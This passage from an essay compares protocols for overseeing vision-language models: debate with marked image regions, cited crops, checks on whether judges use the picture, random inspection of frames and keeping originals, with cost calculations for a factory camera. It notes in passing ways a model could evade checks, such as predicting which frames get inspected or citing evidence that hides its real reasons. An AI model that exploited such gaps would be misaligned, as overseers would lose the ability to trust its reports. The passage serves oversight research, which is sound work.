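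| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6% | 72.0% | 77.3% |

People had labelled 416 of the 582 responses deceptive, so a judge that always gave that verdict would be right 71.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o on its own scored lower than this because it missed half of the deceptive responses. Cohen's kappa allows for the imbalance, with 0 meaning chance agreement with the human labels and 1 meaning perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.30 when judging alone to 0.46 when debating with marked regions, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.41 to 0.50. Both final values are moderate, though independent human raters agreed with the original labels only 85 per cent of the time.

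The judge in the text-only debate probably had the picture throughout, unlike the judge in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment, which had only text. Fang and colleagues describe the debate as "without visual inputs", but their published procedure gives the judge the original image as part of the case, and their text-only prompts differ from the others only in leaving out the instructions about marking. If the judge did have the picture, the difference between the last two columns measures how much it helps to point at parts of a picture the judge already has. That difference ranges from 2.3 to 5.5 points, and the smaller gains amount to fewer than 15 responses. The comparison would not show how much a judge without the picture would gain from a few crops.

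One case shows how pointing to parts of an image can help a judge. A model wrote a charity article about a photograph of a boy in a field, describing him as a wild-herb gatherer with callused hands. After a text-only debate, the judge accepted this as creative storytelling. When a debater could mark the picture, it pointed out soil on the roots and the surrounding wheat, which suggested that the boy was weeding. The judge then called the article deceptive.

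In tests with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, enlarging a region scored highest of the single operations, at 73.3 per cent. Drawing boxes and labels scored 71.2, and estimating depth and outlining objects each scored just under 70. Allowing all of them at once scored 68.4. The lead for enlarging may be noise, because what appears to be the same box-drawing setup scored 73.2 in another of the paper's tests. With GPT-4o, all the options scored within about a point of each other.

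The debates caught 77 of 83 deliberate omissions, which is encouraging, but the judge had access to the reasoning in which the model mentioned what it then omitted. The marked debate also cost 5.5 times as much as a single judgement, and the text-only debate cost 3.4 times as much.

Fang and colleagues add a formal argument that text-only debate loses information about the picture in every round, while marking regions of the picture restores it. The proof assumes that each debater in the text-only version works only from the previous speaker's words. The result therefore doesn't apply when the debaters can see the picture, because they can restore a lost detail at any point.

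### Citing a region, a crop or a moment

Any report can cite its evidence. The line "guard open" could come with a box drawn on the frame, a crop of the guard, or the time in the video when the guard rose. A crop of 400 by 300 pixels contains about 1.4 per cent of a 4K frame and fits on a phone screen, but it may not show which press the guard belongs to. A box keeps the surroundings, but the supervisor has to open the frame to see them. A timestamp takes the supervisor to the moment the guard rose, but the reason it rose may appear a few seconds earlier.

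The software should crop from the original frame, because enlarging the smaller copy that the model received would not show the supervisor any more detail.

A program can check part of a citation. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ScamCourt, a system for deciding whether YouTube videos promote scams. One model argues for the prosecution and one for the defence, and both cite frames and quotations. Before a third model judges the case, a program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the named source and that each cited frame is among those supplied.

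For a frame, this check confirms only that the picture exists, not that it shows what the debater claims. Even if the claim about the frame is true, it may not support the debater's conclusion. In a debate about a video titled "Is Bitconnect a scam?", the defence cited the title as evidence of an investigation. The prosecution cited the video's description, where viewers were invited to join through the speaker's link, and a frame advertising daily profits. All 12 citations passed the check, though only the prosecution was right.

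Wang and colleagues measured how often genuine evidence can mislead judges. They gave judges the original material and an argument for the wrong verdict that cited only real quotations and frames. This overturned 0.7 per cent of initially correct verdicts by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.8 per cent by Claude Opus 5.5 and 4.7 per cent by GPT-6.1-sol. For GLM-4.1V, a small open model, the figure was 57.6 per cent. When judges received arguments for both sides, GLM-4.1V's figure fell to 10.5 per cent, but Claude's rose to 1.6 per cent. The researchers had picked the arguments that best misled a small Qwen model, so arguments aimed at the frontier models might overturn more of their verdicts.

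The judges also saw only twelve frames per video. A debater can't cite a moment the system never sampled, and checking the citations won't reveal that anything happened between the sampled frames.

### When the cited region didn't drive the answer

A citation can be genuine and relevant even if it had little effect on the model's answer, as Liu and colleagues' tests of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner suggested. On questions about small details in large photographs, swapping the crops lowered the two models' accuracy by only 1.0 and 1.6 points, while mistakes in the written reasoning lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2.

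When GPT-4o saw only the crops, it answered correctly from 59 per cent of DeepEyes' sets and 41 per cent of Pixel-Reasoner's. Liu and colleagues then trained a model by rewarding it for crops from which another model could answer, with a larger reward for smaller crops. The share of sufficient crops rose to 76 per cent. Without the reward for small crops, the model drifted towards selecting most or all of the picture. Such crops would pass any test of sufficiency but save the overseer no time.

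A supervisor can use a citation to check a claim or to understand the model. If the crop clearly shows an open guard, the supervisor should stop the press, even if the model relied on something else. But in that case the crop gives no reason to trust the model's next answer, and it could hide the influence of something like the "TESTED OK" tag.

*Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) describes a subtler mismatch. Suppose a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman beside him holds a red one. A close-up of the woman's umbrella correctly shows red, but it doesn't support answering "red" to a question about the boy's umbrella. The researchers measured how much a piece of visual evidence raised the probability of the answer it supported. They then changed the question so that the same evidence supported a different answer, and checked whether it raised the probability of that answer instead.

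The most accurate method tested got 84.6 per cent of the questions right. After the change, however, the newly supported answer gained on average only 7 per cent of the original boost, while the old answer kept 66 per cent. A method that records the object each observation belongs to scored 83.3 per cent and moved 65 per cent of the boost to the newly supported answer. Higher accuracy with attached evidence therefore doesn't prove that a model connects the evidence to the right conclusion. The test works only where there is a fixed list of answers. The two averages also cover somewhat different questions, though the methods ranked in the same order on the questions they shared.

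### Does the judge use the picture?

If a model judges reports in place of a person, someone should check that it uses the attached picture. A common test changes the picture and keeps the text the same. For example, if the picture shows an open guard but the text says the guard is closed, the judge should reject the text. The tester then edits the picture to close the guard, which makes the text true, and the judge should now accept it.

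Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, define a score for this:

$$\text{grounding score} = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes after harmless re-encoding}).$$

The subtraction removes verdicts that change for no good reason. A judge scores 0 if it ignores the pictures or if it examines them carefully but can't make out the edited guard, so a low score alone doesn't show which happened. The judge may also have detected the edit but given more weight to its expectations.

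Khanbayov and Kurban add a test on the unedited picture. The judge compares a correct text with one that contains a single visual error, and the detection rate is how often it prefers the correct one. A judge that can't see the picture should get no more than 50 per cent. A clearly higher rate shows that the judge uses the picture, whatever its grounding score.

Suppose the factory's judge changes its verdict after 40 per cent of edits and 5 per cent of re-encodings, and detects 80 per cent of the errors in unedited frames. Its grounding score is 0.35. Under the paper's assumptions, the judge reads the guard correctly in 80 per cent of the original frames but only 40 per cent of the edited ones, so

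$$0.80 - 0.35 - 0.05 = 0.40$$

is the loss that the edits themselves caused. The factory will use the judge on unedited frames, so the grounding score alone would make it look worse than it is.

The researchers tested nine judges on four sets of questions. In six of the 36 combinations, the grounding score was below 0.20 even though the detection rate was above 50 per cent, so a tester who relied on the score would have rejected a judge that could see the pictures. On the two larger sets, a typical judge responded to only about half of the edits made to details it could read in the original picture.

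The starkest example was Llama-3.2-Vision, which had a detection rate of 100 per cent and a grounding score of 0 on 22 science questions. Some of that contrast came from the scoring, because the judge's underlying ratings shifted after edits but not enough to change its verdict. Most of the judges are also old now. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the highest average grounding score, at 0.70, and an average detection rate of 87 per cent.

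### Looking at every flagged frame

Back at the factory, the model answers the direct question about faults, and software now attaches the frame whenever the answer is yes. Looking at a frame costs the supervisor 0.1, a tenth of the cost of stopping the press. Out of 10,000 frames the model flags 680, and 190 of them show a real fault. The supervisor looks at all 680, stops the press 190 times and never sees the 10 faults that the model missed. The cost per frame is

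$$\frac{680 \times 0.1 + 190 + 10 \times 100}{10{,}000} = 0.126.$$

Without the attached frames it was 0.168. Attaching them therefore raises the share of the image's value that the supervisor recovers only from about 85 to 89 per cent. Looking at the frames prevents 490 unnecessary stops, but the 10 missed faults account for 1,000 of the remaining 1,258 units of loss, and the supervisor has no reason to open the frames for those faults.

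The gain is larger if the factory also changes the model's settings, because false alarms do little harm when somebody looks before stopping the press. Suppose the model flags 99 per cent of faults but also 20 per cent of sound frames. A supervisor who stops the press for every flag loses 0.236 per frame, which is worse than before, while one who looks first loses 0.061 and recovers 96 per cent of the image's value. A developer who tunes the model without knowing whether anyone will look may easily choose the wrong setting.

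None of this helps with the oil leak. The model flags faults in the press, and nobody asked it about the floor.

### Inspecting frames at random

With the original settings, 9,320 frames remain unflagged, and 10 of them show a fault. Looking at one takes 0.1 and saves 0.106 on average, so these looks are barely worthwhile while the model works as expected. They are more useful for checking whether the model still works as expected.

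Suppose dust on the lens reduces the share of faults that the model flags from 95 to 50 per cent. The cost per frame rises from 0.126 to 1.016, slightly more than the cost of ignoring the model and stopping the press at every frame. The number of flags, meanwhile, falls from 680 to 590 per 10,000 frames, which the supervisor might welcome. If the supervisor looks at 300 unflagged frames chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missed fault is 96 per cent, compared with 28 per cent when the lens is clean. Checking these frames costs 30 units, less than a third of the cost of one missed fault. Finding one missed fault could still be bad luck, so it is sensible to inspect more frames before blaming the model.

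Inspecting random frames can also reveal what nobody thought to ask about. Oil is visible in one frame out of 200, so 300 random frames have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one that shows the leak. If the leak lasts for only one afternoon, though, the frames that show it will be close together, so the supervisor should spread the inspections over the whole week.

A random-number generator should pick the frames, because a model that could predict the choice could limit its false reassurances to the other frames. The sample has to include frames that earlier software discarded, such as the empty tunnels in the mine. Supervisors should look at each frame before they read the line about it, since a reassuring report can make people look less carefully. Even then, an inspector who searches only for open guards may overlook the oil, and no inspection can reveal something the camera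 didn't record.

### Keeping the originals

Citations and random inspection work only if the frame still exists, so the factory should keep the original frame, the smaller copy that the model received, and the line as the model first wrote it. Suppose an engineer later finds the crack in the press. If the crack is visible in the original but not in the copy, the model should have been given a sharper image. If the copy shows it clearly, the engineer can give the model the copy again and ask about the crack, which helps to show whether the model failed to detect it or detected it but didn't report it correctly.

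Overseers can also use the originals to answer questions that nobody had when the model wrote the line, such as what colour the mugs in the robot's note were. The first drafts that California police must keep show what an officer changed, but a court also needs the recording to learn what a draft left out.

Storage limits how long a factory can keep the original frames, because a raw 4K frame takes up about 25 megabytes. Compression reduces the size but may smear a three-pixel crack. Keeping frames for a long time also creates a detailed record of the people who work at the press. If nobody opens the originals until after an accident, they can only help explain it.

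### The protocols side by side

Several of these protocols work better in combination. Suppose two describers each answer the direct question, and the supervisor looks at every frame that either flags. The cost falls from 0.126 to 0.037 per frame if their errors are independent, but it doesn't fall at all if they always make the same errors.

The table gives costs in the factory's units wherever the example provides them. They include the losses from missed faults.

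| Protocol | What the overseer gets | What can stay hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, written without a question | A few facts that the model chose | Anything the line omits or gets wrong | 0.82 per frame |
| A direct question about every frame | The model's answer about a fault | Missed faults and anything nobody asked about | 0.168 per frame |
| The same question to two models | Their disagreements | Errors that both make | 0.12 to 0.168 per frame, plus a second model |
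| Debate before a blind judge | Arguments and contradictions | Facts that neither debater mentions; invented details | Several model calls per dispute |
| Debate with marked regions | Parts of the picture that the debaters chose | Anything that neither debater points to | 5.5 times a single judgement in Fang and colleagues' test |
| Cited crops or timestamps | A piece of evidence for each claim | The surroundings, contrary evidence and the model's real reasons | A glance per claim |
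| Looking at every flagged frame | The full frame behind each alarm | Faults that the model doesn't flag | 0.126 per frame |
| Random inspection of unflagged frames | Full frames that no model selected | Rare events outside the sample | 0.1 per look |
| Keeping the originals | Any recorded frame, at a later date | A problem nobody goes back to look for | Storage, and the privacy of the people filmed |
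| Looking at every frame | Everything the camera recorded | Whatever a tired viewer overlooks | 0.12 per frame, if attention never flags |
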